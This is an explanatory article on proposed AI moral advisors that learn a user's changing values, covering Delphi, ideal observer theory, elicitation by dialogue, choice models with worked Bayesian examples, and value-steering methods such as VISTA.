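# AI moral advisors that learn the changing values of a person or community

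## What is an AI moral advisor, and why must it learn values?

An AI moral advisor is software that helps a person reason about what they ought to do and leaves the decision to them. It works from the person's own values, brings in facts they lack, and reports which options fit those values best. Philosophers also call it an "artificial moral advisor" or "artificial ethics assistant". Most complete designs are still proposals, though researchers have built and tested many of the parts.

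Proposals for AI moral advisors came out of a debate about moral enhancement, the attempt to improve people's moral judgment or conduct by technical means. Much of that debate concerned biological methods, such as drugs that might reduce aggression. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, instead proposed software, which stays outside the body and which people can ignore. Their argument starts with small failures. For example, someone who cares about recycling throws an empty cup in the wrong bin because they don't know what the cup is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin will go. This person has sound values but lacks information and the time to use it.

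### Dana's decision

In an invented example, Dana cares about her family and the climate. Her ageing parents live a long flight away, and she must decide whether to visit them.

Dana's values are family and the climate, the things she considers important across many situations. A preference is narrower because it ranks particular options. Dana may prefer the train to the plane because she cares about the climate, or simply because she hates airports. A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a community expect one another to follow. Her relatives may expect grown children to come home for the holidays, while her friends may expect one another to give up flying. An advisor has to distinguish values, preferences and norms, since a dislike of airports is not a moral reason and Dana may not accept her friends' rule.

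The advisor would need some ordinary facts, such as the emissions from the flight, the alternatives, and the state of Dana's parents' health. It would also need to know whether Dana cares about the total amount of carbon in the air or about her own part in putting it there, and whether a visit from a brother this year would be enough or she thinks she owes her parents her own presence. Two people could both name family and the climate as their values, answer these questions differently, and rightly get different advice.

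Dana could also need more than one kind of help. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) starts with a similar character, Flora, who cares about animals and the environment and cannot decide what to order for lunch. The paper describes three ways people may fall short of their own moral standards, all of which could apply to Dana. She may conclude that she should not fly and then book the ticket anyway. She may misjudge what her values imply, perhaps because she has never looked up what a flight emits. Or she may doubt her values and wonder whether she should put two parents ahead of the many strangers whom climate change will harm. The paper concentrates on misjudgment, where supplying facts and checking inferences can help most.

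### Machines that decide and machines that give verdicts

A machine can follow ethical rules without being an advisor. Designers could give a driverless car rules for choosing whom to hit in an unavoidable crash, and the car would act on them without consulting anyone. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, discusses proposals to extend this to human conduct through "ethics machines" that would make people's decisions for them or override the bad ones. Defenders of these machines point out that they do not tire or favour friends as people do. Lara objects that people who only have to obey have lost their autonomy, because the reasons for acting come from the designer.

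Software can also steer people without commanding them. If a travel app pre-selected the train for Dana, she could still choose the flight, but the app would be exploiting people's habit of accepting defaults. Lara considers this kind of nudge a threat to autonomy too, because it bypasses a person's reasoning. He does not object to nudges that make people stop and think, such as a prompt to wait a day before buying.

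A verdict machine only takes a description of an act and returns a moral judgment. The best-documented example is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Its public demonstration drew more than four million queries. A journal version of the paper followed in 2025.

Delphi's makers started with T5, a language model from Google. A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. They took a version of T5 that had already had extra training on common-sense questions and fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on new examples to adapt it to a narrower job. The examples came from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations that the team assembled from four existing datasets. The people who made the judgments were mostly educated,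 white crowdworkers in the United States.

Delphi handles context well. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that its answers to unseen examples matched crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time. Two general-purpose language models of the period, GPT-3 and GPT-4, matched them 60.2% and 79.5% of the time without being given examples.

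That score measures agreement with a particular group of people. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the first Delphi paper, describes Delphi as a model of p(j | s), the probability of a judgment j given a situation s. At best, such a model reproduces the spread of answers one would get by polling the people who supplied its training data.

Another problem for Dana is that the formula has a term for the situation but none for the person asking. If she typed in "flying to visit my ageing parents", she would get the same short phrase as anyone else who typed those words. If she added that she worries about the climate, the answer might well shift, but towards what the crowd thinks of someone with that worry.

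Delphi also learned the blind spots of the crowd whose judgments it was trained on. It labels eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. When Jiang and colleagues tested about 8,000 statements that assign basic human rights to different groups, Delphi's output denied the right in 1.3% of cases, most often for poor and homeless people. They then built a hybrid that adds explicit rules, such as a rule against killing, and searches for the overall judgment that breaks the fewest logical constraints. It scored 3.7 points higher than plain Delphi on morally loaded trick questions and 2 points lower on ordinary ones. The rules came from a philosopher's account of common morality, but users can read them and in principle could edit them to suit their own views, which would make the system more like an advisor and less like a machine that only gives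 verdicts. The team says plainly that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's day-to-day ethical decisions.

### From the ideal observer to the advisor

Giubilini and Savulescu took their model from moral philosophy. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed an account of what moral statements mean. As Ben-Moshe explains in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, applying an ethical term to something means saying that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. So "flying is wrong" would mean, roughly, that such an observer would disapprove of flying. Firth gave the observer six traits and accepted that any plausible description of one would be "a partial description of God".

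The usual objection is that this observer is too far above us. Ben-Moshe argues that it is then unclear how we could find out its reactions or why they should move us. Dana's case shows another problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) describes. Firth's observer has no particular interests and no emotions, yet most people think that loyalty to one's family is a virtue, and that a parent who regarded their own child as one among millions would be monstrous. An observer with no attachments may be a poor guide to what Dana owes her parents.

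Giubilini and Savulescu kept much of Firth's list and changed it where a working advisor would need something different.

| Firth's ideal observer | The artificial moral advisor |
|---|---|
| Knows every non-moral fact | Gathers the facts that the user's values make relevant |
| Holds all those facts in mind at once | Processes far more information than the user could |
| Has no particular interests | Favours nobody, unless the user tells it to |
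| Has no emotions | Has none either, but may advise on which emotions fit a situation |
| Is consistent | Gives the same advice for the same values and facts |
| Is otherwise a normal human being | Is not a person; the user supplies the human part |

The largest change is that the advisor has no moral standpoint of its own from which to judge acts right or wrong. Its advice always takes the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this." This removes Dana's problem with loyalty, because she can tell the advisor that her parents matter more to her than strangers do.

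The user supplies principles, and the software collects information, works out how well each option complies with those principles, and ranks the options. A strict utilitarian's advisor would rank options only by expected benefit, while someone else's might give benefit limited weight alongside religious duties. People who share a general outlook but not the details could pick a ready-made version, such as one prepared by Catholic experts. A couple could share their settings, so that a vegetarian partner's views would count when the other booked a restaurant.

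Experts would also set minimum limits, which Giubilini and Savulescu call "moral filters", because otherwise the advisor would help a psychopath as efficiently as it helps a saint. The filters could rule out any advice to kill or steal. Giubilini and Savulescu concede that killing or stealing is occasionally justified, but reply that such cases are rare and that people are no worse off than before if the advisor stays silent on them. They defend the filters on political grounds, as basic rules like those that liberal societies already enforce on people who disagree about morality. This defense seems reasonable for murder, but it helps less with deciding who the experts should be or how much they may forbid.

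Such an advisor would sometimes give answers that its user finds hard to accept. Suppose Dana enters a principle of doing the most good for the most people, and the advisor tells her to stay at home and give the fare to charity. Giubilini and Savulescu count such moments as a benefit, because they push a person towards reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes this as the state in which people have revised their principles and their judgments about cases until the two agree. Dana might decide that the visit is an indulgence after all, or she might keep her judgment that she should go and weaken the principle to allow it. Philosophers call the result narrow reflective equilibrium if she works within one moral outlook, and wide if she also weighs rival outlooks against her own. Delphi covers only half of this process because, as Jiang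 and colleagues acknowledge, it generalises from judgments about cases and has no principles with which to correct them.

### How much of the thinking the user does

Proposals for using AI to improve moral decisions differ most in how much they leave to the user, and philosophers classify them as exhaustive, auxiliary or Socratic on that basis.

In an exhaustive system, the designers choose the moral theory, the machine works out what to do, and people comply. The ethics machines that Lara criticises are of this kind. Delphi could become part of such a system if somebody enforced its verdicts, though its makers don't intend this. One problem with exhaustive systems is that people do not agree on a moral theory. These systems also risk preventing moral opinion from changing after they are programmed. For example, a machine built on the common morality of the early nineteenth century would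 have continued to treat slavery as acceptable.

An auxiliary system takes the user's values as its standard and gives advice that the user may reject. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor is the usual example. Critics say this advisor still leaves the user too passive. Dana could accept its ranking without understanding how it follows from what she cares about, and if the software failed, she would decide no better than before. O'Neill and colleagues similarly worry that people will adopt beliefs and make choices because an assistant recommends them, without adequate reasons of their own.

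A Socratic system questions the user, who proposes a decision and then defends it in dialogue. Lara favours this design because it trains a person to decide well without the machine.

Auxiliary and Socratic designs overlap. Giubilini and Savulescu's auxiliary advisor would also ask questions, and could propose values that the user had not considered. A Socratic assistant would need some record of Dana's other commitments to point out that her decision conflicts with them. Both designs are AI moral advisors in the sense defined above, and both have to learn about the person. An exhaustive system does not have to learn about the person, and it falls outside the definition because it takes the decision away from them.

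### Why a list of values is not enough

The simplest way for Dana to tell an advisor her values would be to type in "family" and "the climate." The list would be accurate, but it wouldn't settle whether she should fly to see her parents, because flying serves family and staying home serves the climate. She could add weights, 60 for family and 40 for the climate, but it isn't clear what those numbers would measure. To apply them, the advisor would have to know how much carbon she is willing to emit for a week with her parents, and hardly anyone knows that figure for themselves.

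Giubilini and Savulescu saw part of this problem. Many people don't consciously hold a moral theory, so they could not give the software precise instructions. They propose that the advisor ask the user what is right in various circumstances, store the answers, and use them to work out a set of rules for that person. Dana, for example, may not know how she ranks family against the climate in general, but still be quite sure that she would fly to a funeral and not for a long weekend.

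Even a good set of answers goes out of date. Suppose Dana's father falls. She may now think she must go, even though she cares about the climate as much as before. A year later, she may have read a lot about climate change and decided that she had been making excuses. O'Neill and colleagues observe that people look back and judge that they were mistaken about right and wrong, and that their priorities shift. Some doubt that people have settled values to report at all. An advisor that kept only the original answers would miss both changes, and one that noticed Dana choosing differently would still have to find out whether her situation or her values had changed.

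So the advisor has to keep learning. The possible methods O'Neill and colleagues list are surveys, questions aimed at gaps in what the system knows, inference from a person's behaviour, comparison with other people, and the user's corrections to earlier advice. In 2022, they considered some of these methods quite futuristic and the existing attempts rudimentary.

Behaviour seems the most convenient source, since the user doesn't have to do anything extra, but people don't always act on their values. Suppose Dana flew to see her parents four times last year. An advisor that learned from her bookings might infer that she values family far more than the climate. But perhaps she thought each time that she was flying too much, and went because she felt guilty about saying no. Her bookings would be the same in both cases, and in the second, the advisor would recommend the behaviour she had hoped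 it would help her change.

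## How can an AI find out what a person values by talking with them?

Dana could tell an advisor why she flew to her parents so often, which her bookings can't show. But what people first say about their values is often vague, so a good interview starts with an open question, moves to a concrete case, and asks why the case matters. The system then restates what it has understood, and the person corrects it. Researchers have built these steps into separate systems, mostly for purposes other than moral advice.

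### From an open question to a corrected summary

An open question lets the person choose the subject. *GuideLLM* (2025), which describes an AI interviewer for autobiographies, includes sample questions about the most important value in human life and how it has guided the person's choices. The next question is about a time when that value was tested. An advisor needs a concrete case because almost everyone says that family matters, and the advisor learns little from that answer about what they would give up for it.

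Consumer researchers follow up with a technique called laddering. As *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) explains, the interviewer keeps asking why until the person has no further answer, usually after reaching a value or a goal. *LadderTeam* (2026) has a language model do this when people trying out software say something vague, such as "Something feels off". The model first asks a multiple-choice question to establish what the person is talking about, then asks for reasons.

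An AI can summarize a conversation to give the person specific claims to reject. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype in which a language model reads the transcript of a moral disagreement and lists where the two sides agreed, where they differed, and where they might agree on points they never discussed.

Suppose an advisor asks Dana what matters most to her about the visit, and she says that her family comes first. The advisor then asks what she would do if her parents were well and her brother were already going that week. Dana says she would probably still fly. When the advisor asks why, she says that her mother would be hurt and that she would hear about it for months. The advisor sums up, "Being with your parents matters more to you than the climate, even when they have other company."

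"No, that's me giving in," says Dana. "If one of them were ill I'd be on the next plane. For an ordinary weekend I'd rather stay at home and ring them." The advisor changes its summary to "You would fly when your parents need you. For ordinary visits the climate comes first, and you don't want guilt to decide." Dana agrees, but then remembers her father's eightieth birthday, which she is certainly going to even though nobody will need her there.

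The original summary fitted everything Dana had said by then, but it would have led to bad advice. Asking Dana to make a series of choices between flying and staying at home would have led to the same mistake, because Dana does choose to fly. The birthday shows that the corrected summary needs more work too.

*ComVas* (Padhi, Dognin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system whose users select values from a menu of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and then receive answers that fit their selection. Like a typed list, a selection from this menu would not settle whether Dana should fly.

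### Letting a language model ask the questions

Open-ended elicitation by language models goes back to *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). Until then, people who wanted software to follow their preferences usually had to label examples or write instructions. Li and colleagues instead had GPT-4 question people in one of three ways: inventing cases for them to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open questions.

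The study had 388 participants and three topics. One topic, given to 121 participants, was when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Each person spent up to five minutes answering GPT-4's questions or, in a comparison group, writing a paragraph about their views. They then judged new cases, and GPT-4 used what they had said or written to predict their judgments. Its score was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer. If it put the chance of a "yes" at 80% and the person said no, it scored 0.2. The researchers measured how far and how quickly the scores rose above GPT-4's score with no information about the person.

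On the bread question, all three styles of questioning beat having no information, though it is less clear that they beat the paragraphs participants wrote. Yes-or-no questions came out ahead, but with about 30 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

In one transcript, a participant had no problem with stealing bread to feed a family but objected to stealing it to get back at the company that made it. The questions revealed that this person cared about the thief's motive. Asking the participant to label a list of thefts as right or wrong would have revealed this only if whoever wrote the list had thought to vary the motive.

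People also leave things out when they describe their own views. In the part of the study about email addresses, one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu. Dana could similarly write that she flies only in emergencies and forget to mention birthdays. A well-chosen question would catch the omission, but Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) note in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* that language models have struggled to ask informative questions, and they add a numerical model to help choose the next one.

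### Working out a view during the dialogue

Dana may not have had a view about ordinary weekends until the advisor described it wrongly. Psychologists have argued that people often construct their preferences when they face a new question. Blair, Larson and Law designed a dialogue with this in mind in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025).

In their main study, 21 people explained what they meant by respectful behaviour. They watched a character collect apples and rubbish on a small grid of orchards, where other characters owned some of the land. The software sorted examples of the character's behaviour into groups and showed one typical example from each, so that people saw a varied set. Participants said what was or wasn't respectful about each one. A language model, GPT-3.5, then guessed which features they were basing their judgements on and suggested others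 they might consider. They replied, and could revise their earlier comments if their idea of respect had changed. Participants were then asked about the example whose classification was most uncertain.

The dialogue took about 16 minutes. Participants then labelled 50 scenarios so the team could compare the dialogue with three alternatives. A second study with nine people did the same for dilemmas in which a driverless car must harm one group or another.

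| How the system learned | Respect: correct predictions | Car dilemmas: correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Comments on examples, without the reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| A small neural network for each person, trained on 30 of their labels | 59% | 79% |
| One small neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. Pooling everyone's labels therefore taught the network nothing about respect, probably because people meant such different things by it. The researchers counted 12 features that participants relied on, and only two of them used the same set. One person cared only whether the character stayed in its own orchard. Many others had conditional rules, which are hard to infer from a few labels but easy to state in a sentence.

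The car dilemmas suggest that talking doesn't always work better. Participants agreed with one another more in these dilemmas, and 30 plain choices predicted their judgments much better than the dialogue did. One participant reported deciding several hard cases on "first instinct" or "vibes", which are difficult to explain to an interviewer. Nine people is a very small sample, though, and GPT-3.5 was far weaker than current models. A newer model might make better use of the same conversation, but it couldn't use reasons that people were unable to give.

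The dialogue also changed some of the views it was meant to record. At least five of the 21 people in the respect study reconsidered their definition after seeing the system's suggestions. *What Do You Mean?* (2025) reports a similar change in conversations about planning events, in which people moved from one-word ideas such as "Enjoy" to balancing their own interests with other people's. More than a third of the participants in those conversations felt the AI had lost track of what they meant.

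Such changes may be the purpose of reflection, or people may be adopting the machine's ideas. Li and colleagues looked for such an effect and found none. People who had talked with GPT-4 judged the test cases much like people who had only written a paragraph. But the study compared whole groups, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment with 200 adults, found a temporary shift in people's value priorities after they talked with a language model.

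### Inferring values from ordinary conversation

An advisor could also learn a person's values from conversations about other things. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people, mostly in their early twenties, to chat for several weeks with Day, a chatbot that behaved like a friend and whose instructions did not mention values. A language model then used the chats to predict how each person had answered a questionnaire with 57 items about 19 values.

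On a six-point scale, 30.1% of the predictions matched the person's own answer and 63.6% came within one point. Random guesses would match one time in six and come within one point at most half the time, so the chats contained information about people's values. But the margin is modest, and a guess based on what most people value would probably beat random guessing too.

Yun and colleagues found the largest mismatches on two values, protecting one's public image and having power over others, where the model misread things people had said. It rated avoiding shame 6 out of 6 for a woman who had described herself as shy, but she rated it 3 and said she didn't really care what other people thought of her. The model also took one participant's curiosity about how people react as a wish to control them.

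The model made other errors because it had little or no evidence. One man rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had not talked about it. When he read the model's explanation, he began to doubt his own answer. Another participant had mentioned a cheap kebab, which the model treated as evidence that he did not care about wealth.

Some of the disagreements came from problems with the questionnaire. A few participants realised they had misread questions, and one said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of a scale. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, five of the 20 preferred the one inferred from their chats to the one based on their questionnaire answers.

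Longer interviews that ask people directly about their lives should leave fewer gaps. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI interviewer to hold two-hour spoken interviews with more than 1,000 Americans, then built a simulation of each person from their interview. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), simulations built from interviews with 1,052 people reproduced their answers to a national social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But predicting survey answers is easier than knowing what Dana would want in a situation she has never faced.

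An AI can now interview tens of thousands of people. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer held open-ended conversations in 70 languages. The interviews took seven days, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. They asked about people's hopes and fears for AI, but did not produce a value profile of each person.

### Training a system to discuss morality

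All these interviewers are general-purpose language models with special instructions. *MoralDial* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to train chatbots specifically for moral discussion. Its training examples are about 384,000 discussions with simulated users, assembled from existing collections of moral questions, answers and "rules of thumb", such as that you shouldn't slap people. In these discussions, the chatbot answers a moral question, explains its answer, revises the answer if the user states a rule that the answer breaks, or applies a rule from earlier in the discussion to a new question.

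MoralDial's training helped most with explanation. For a chatbot called Blenderbot, the agreement between its answers and the reasons it gave for them rose from 44.9 to 68.3, on a scale from −100 to 100. Its agreement with the earlier rule when it answered a new question hardly changed, from 46.4 to 47.5. Applying earlier rules matters more for an advisor than explaining answers, because it has to apply what Dana said about weekends to the next trip she asks about. MoralDial also did not train the chatbot to ask users what they value. The simulated user states a rule, and the chatbot defers to it.

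Later chatbots are far more fluent, but they may not adjust much to the person they are talking with. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) compared 15,881 conversations between people and ChatGPT with 10,784 conversations between two people. Software scored how strongly each message expressed five moral themes, including care, fairness and loyalty. ChatGPT's scores started high and stayed nearly flat, whereas scores in conversations between people rose gradually through the middle of the conversation. ChatGPT also used more moral language than its users on all five themes.

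This measures moral wording, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT stuck to its opinions. A chatbot could reverse its view of flying in equally moral language and get the same score. The two sets of conversations also differed in purpose, and the ChatGPT models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 Mini, all of them since overtaken by newer models. Still, the pattern would be a problem in an interview about values, because if the advisor supplies most of the moral vocabulary, Dana may choose among its words instead of finding her own.

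### What people leave out and what the interviewer puts in

People don't mention everything they value. Dana might talk about flights for an hour without bringing up honesty, because the decision doesn't involve it. The advisor should record how much she values honesty as unknown, and ask about it if she later considers falsely telling her mother that the flights are full.

People also want to look good, to others and sometimes to themselves. One participant in Yun and colleagues' study thought questionnaires go wrong because people give answers that make them feel better. Another rated caring for nature 5 out of 6, while the model gave her a 2. She thought the 2 was fair because she cares about nature but does little for it. An advisor would find that difference sooner by asking what she did the last time caring for nature meant giving something up than by asking how much she cares. Her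 answer would not settle whether the advisor should work from the 5 or the 2, and she may want its help because she falls short of the 5.

The interviewer's framing is harder to remove. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes an AI instructed to stay strictly neutral, keep its replies to two or three sentences, and help people separate what they know from what they assume. The study compares a seven-minute conversation with this AI to seven minutes of writing answers to similar questions, which is a good way to find out what the AI itself contributes. But even a neutral interviewer has to choose how to word its questions. Dana will probably talk about duty if the advisor asks what she owes her parents, but she may talk about her father's jokes if it asks what she would miss by staying at home. The advisor can ask both questions, show her the two answers,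 and let her say which is closer to the reason she would go.

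## How are answers and feedback turned into a model of a person's values?

Dana has told the advisor that she would fly when her parents need her, and that she doesn't want to decide out of guilt. To apply this to a trip she hasn't mentioned, the advisor needs a model that predicts her choice from what she has said and done. The simplest is a choice model, a formula that uses the weights a person gives to the features of each option to predict which one they will choose. Newer systems store a person's values in other forms, such as a written summary or a list of numbers that only a computer can interpret.

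### Working backwards from Dana's choices

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train language models on people's comparisons of their answers. It sets the probability of choosing option A over option B at

1 / (1 + exp(−d))

where exp is the exponential function and d is the weighted difference between the options. To calculate d, the advisor takes the difference between A and B on each feature, multiplies it by the weight the person gives that feature, and adds up the results. When d is 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option. As d grows, A becomes more likely but never certain, which allows for people choosing differently from one day to the next.

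Suppose that flying scores +1 on family and −1 on climate, relative to staying at home. The advisor considers two hypotheses about Dana:

- Family first, with a weight of 2 for family and 1 for climate. Then d = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, and the chance that she flies is 73%.
- Climate first, with a weight of 1 for family and 2 for climate. Then d = 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, and the chance that she flies is 27%.

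The advisor starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 50%. When Dana flies, the advisor uses Bayes' rule: it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance of her flying under that hypothesis, then rescales the two results so that they add up to 100%. One flight raises "family first" to 73%, a second to 88% and a third to 95%. The four flights she took last year would bring it to 98%. Staying home once would cancel out one flight.

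The advisor would then be almost certain of something that Dana denies, because it has compared only two explanations. Dana's explanation is that she puts the climate first but gives in to guilt. The advisor could add this as a third hypothesis, with weights of 1 for family, 2 for climate and 2 for avoiding guilt. If flying scores +1 on avoiding guilt, then d = 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, the same as for "family first". Both hypotheses then give the same prediction for every such visit, so the advisor could not distinguish them by observing more flights. It would have to ask about a trip that Dana wouldn't feel guilty about skipping, such as a surprise visit. "Family first" still gives a 73% chance that she goes, while the guilt hypothesis now gives 27%.

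The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio. If Dana's weights were 4 and 2, family would still count twice as much as the climate, but d would be 2 and the chance of flying would be 88%. The weights therefore reflect both what a person cares about and how consistently they act on it.

### Learning who should get a kidney

The features and scores in Dana's example were given, but a real advisor has to find out which features people consider relevant. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) proposed describing dilemmas by their morally relevant features, collecting people's judgments, and training a model on them. They wanted a model that people could read, because in ethics it is important to be able to explain why an action is right.

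Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, developed this into a procedure for deciding who should receive a donated kidney. One of their examples is a transplant surgeon who got a call at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose between patients. The procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of a patient should influence the decision and which should not.
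2. They merge duplicates, clarify vague answers, add features that ethicists have proposed, and ask new participants to check the list.
3. Participants choose between two patients when some features favour one and some favour the other. They can also flip a coin, which helps to show which differences are too small to matter to them.
4. A computer fits a model to each person's choices and tests it on choices it has not seen.
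5. The researchers adjust the model to estimate what the person would judge if they were informed, impartial and not confused.

The third step relies on choices because people seem better at saying which features matter than how much each one matters. In early surveys, nearly everyone agreed that urgency and time on the waiting list should count, and a large majority agreed that race, gender and wealth should not. Respondents disagreed about criminal records and whether patients with children should have priority.

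For the last step, researchers could vary how much information participants get and measure how their judgments change. They could describe patients by three features and then by nine to see whether the extra detail confuses people. To reduce bias, they could hide a patient's race and then check whether the model still favours one group, since a postcode can also reveal race. The surgeon would compare a snap judgment made at 3 a.m. with the model's prediction of the surgeon's judgment in better conditions, and would have reason to stop and reflect if the two differed.

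Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg called this work preliminary and had not tested all of these corrections. They also count favouritism towards one's family as a bias. That is reasonable for a surgeon choosing between patients, but correcting it in Dana's case would bring back the problem with Firth's ideal observer, so her advisor would first have to ask which of her partialities she stands by.

### Rules that simple weights miss

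A weighted sum may also misdescribe how people think. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. Half used thresholds or otherwise transformed the features. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, whereas a model with a single weight for dependents counts a third child as much as the first. Others ignored waiting time until it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

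In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built models that can represent such rules. Each model first transforms each feature, for example by turning the number of dependents into "none" or "some", and then adds up the results. One feature can also change how another counts. The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 55 people from two earlier studies of kidney decisions. These models predicted about 90% of the choices not used to fit them, but an ordinary weighted model did almost exactly as well, predicting 90% in one study and 89% in the other.

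So the benefit was mostly a better description. For one participant, the new model showed that having any dependents mattered far more than having several, and that extra years of life counted only for patients with no dependents. The ordinary model showed neither, though it was almost as accurate (76% against 78%). The better description matters for an advisor because Dana could recognise or reject a rule like "the climate comes first unless a parent is ill", but she could hardly check a weight of 1.4.

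### Showing people what the model inferred

The kidney studies described each patient by four to six features. The options in everyday dilemmas differ in far more ways, and a model may attribute a choice to the wrong difference. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. A person would guess that the student likes small classes, but under a standard choice model it is just as plausible that the student likes names that come early in the alphabet.

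In this method, a language model writes reasons for choosing each option in a large set of dilemmas, then groups the reasons into ten dimensions, such as privacy. The choice model learns weights only for those dimensions. After each choice, the person sees a few inferences the model would draw from it, in plain words, and can confirm, remove or regrade them. The final weights balance fitting the person's choices against staying close to the inferences they approved.

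In an experiment with 450 people on moral dilemmas, restricting the model to these dimensions improved its predictions of new choices, and people's edits improved them further. Participants also preferred the resulting profiles. But the dimensions are far from complete, capturing only about 14 to 17% of the variation between options across dilemmas, films and wines. Someone whose reason fell outside the ten would not see it listed.

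With this method, after Dana takes a flight, the screen might show that she puts her family above the climate. If she says "No, that's me giving in," removing that line would change the weights behind the next prediction as well as the wording of the summary.

Schaich Borg's *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence* describes a "moral GPS". People would train and correct a readable model of their moral views while they were calm, and it would later warn them about decisions that did not fit those views. Schaich Borg's team was still developing it and had applied the approach mainly to kidney allocation.

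### Placing a person in a learned space

The models so far all use named features. A system can also learn its own dimensions from many people's choices and give each user a position in that space, so that people who choose alike end up close together. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) does this with two neural networks. The first, an encoder, takes a few of a user's choices and estimates the user's position and the uncertainty of that estimate. The second takes a position and an option and returns a score. The difference between two options' scores replaces d in the choice formula.

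During training, the computer adjusts both networks until they predict people's choices well. A penalty keeps the estimated positions near a common starting point unless people's choices give enough evidence to move them. After training, the system can estimate a new user's position from a handful of choices without retraining.

Poddar and colleagues wanted to avoid averaging over people who disagree. In one test, they simulated two users who compared answers from language models, one preferring the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. They kept only the comparisons on which the users disagreed. A single model for both users predicted the preferred answer about half the time, no better than chance, while their method, variational preference learning, was right about 75% of the time. With four users, its accuracy fell to 61%, against 53% for the single model. They simulated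 the users because no large collection of real, conflicting preferences existed.

A system can also use its uncertainty to choose its next question. For each candidate question, it calculates how much each possible answer would reduce its uncertainty and averages these reductions, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then asks the question with the largest average, which is called the expected information gain. This is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the result of a fair coin toss.

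For the two original hypotheses about Dana, asking whether she would fly for an ordinary visit is worth 0.16 bits of information. Asking about a funeral, which scores +4 on family and −1 on climate, is worth only 0.06 bits, because Dana will almost certainly say yes under either hypothesis. "Family first" gives a 99.9% chance that she flies, and "climate first" gives 88%. The best question also depends on what the advisor already knows. After three flights, asking about another ordinary visit is worth just 0.03 bits. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues' system reached the same performance with half as many questions when it chose the most informative ones.

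### VISTA: from a few survey answers to a steered language model

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, October 2026) combined these ideas and tested them on real people's values. Its main data came from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about subjects such as religion, politics, immigration and science. The study used 5,652 respondents from the United States and Britain, each of whom had answered about 130 questions, and set aside 848 of these respondents for testing.

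VISTA's encoder converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, combines them, and estimates the person's position on 32 learned dimensions, with an uncertainty for each. A short calculation then adjusts the position to fit that person's answers more closely. A value model uses the position to score possible answers to new questions. Because the model scores the text of an answer, it can also handle questions not in its training data.

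Next, a language model has to use the profile. Xu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, without retraining it. Instead, another small network turns the person's position into a list of numbers, which VISTA adds to the language model's internal activity at one layer while it processes a question. This method, called steering, pushes the model towards the answers that the person would give.

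The table shows how often each method correctly predicted a person's answers that the system had not seen. Contested questions are those on which people's answers were fairly evenly split.

| Method | All questions | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| Value model, person's own profile | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| Value model, no information about the person | 72.7% | 58.7% |
| Language model steered by the person's profile | 64.9% | 55.5% |
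| Language model steered by an average profile | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Language model with the person's answers in its prompt | 62.3% | 55.2% |

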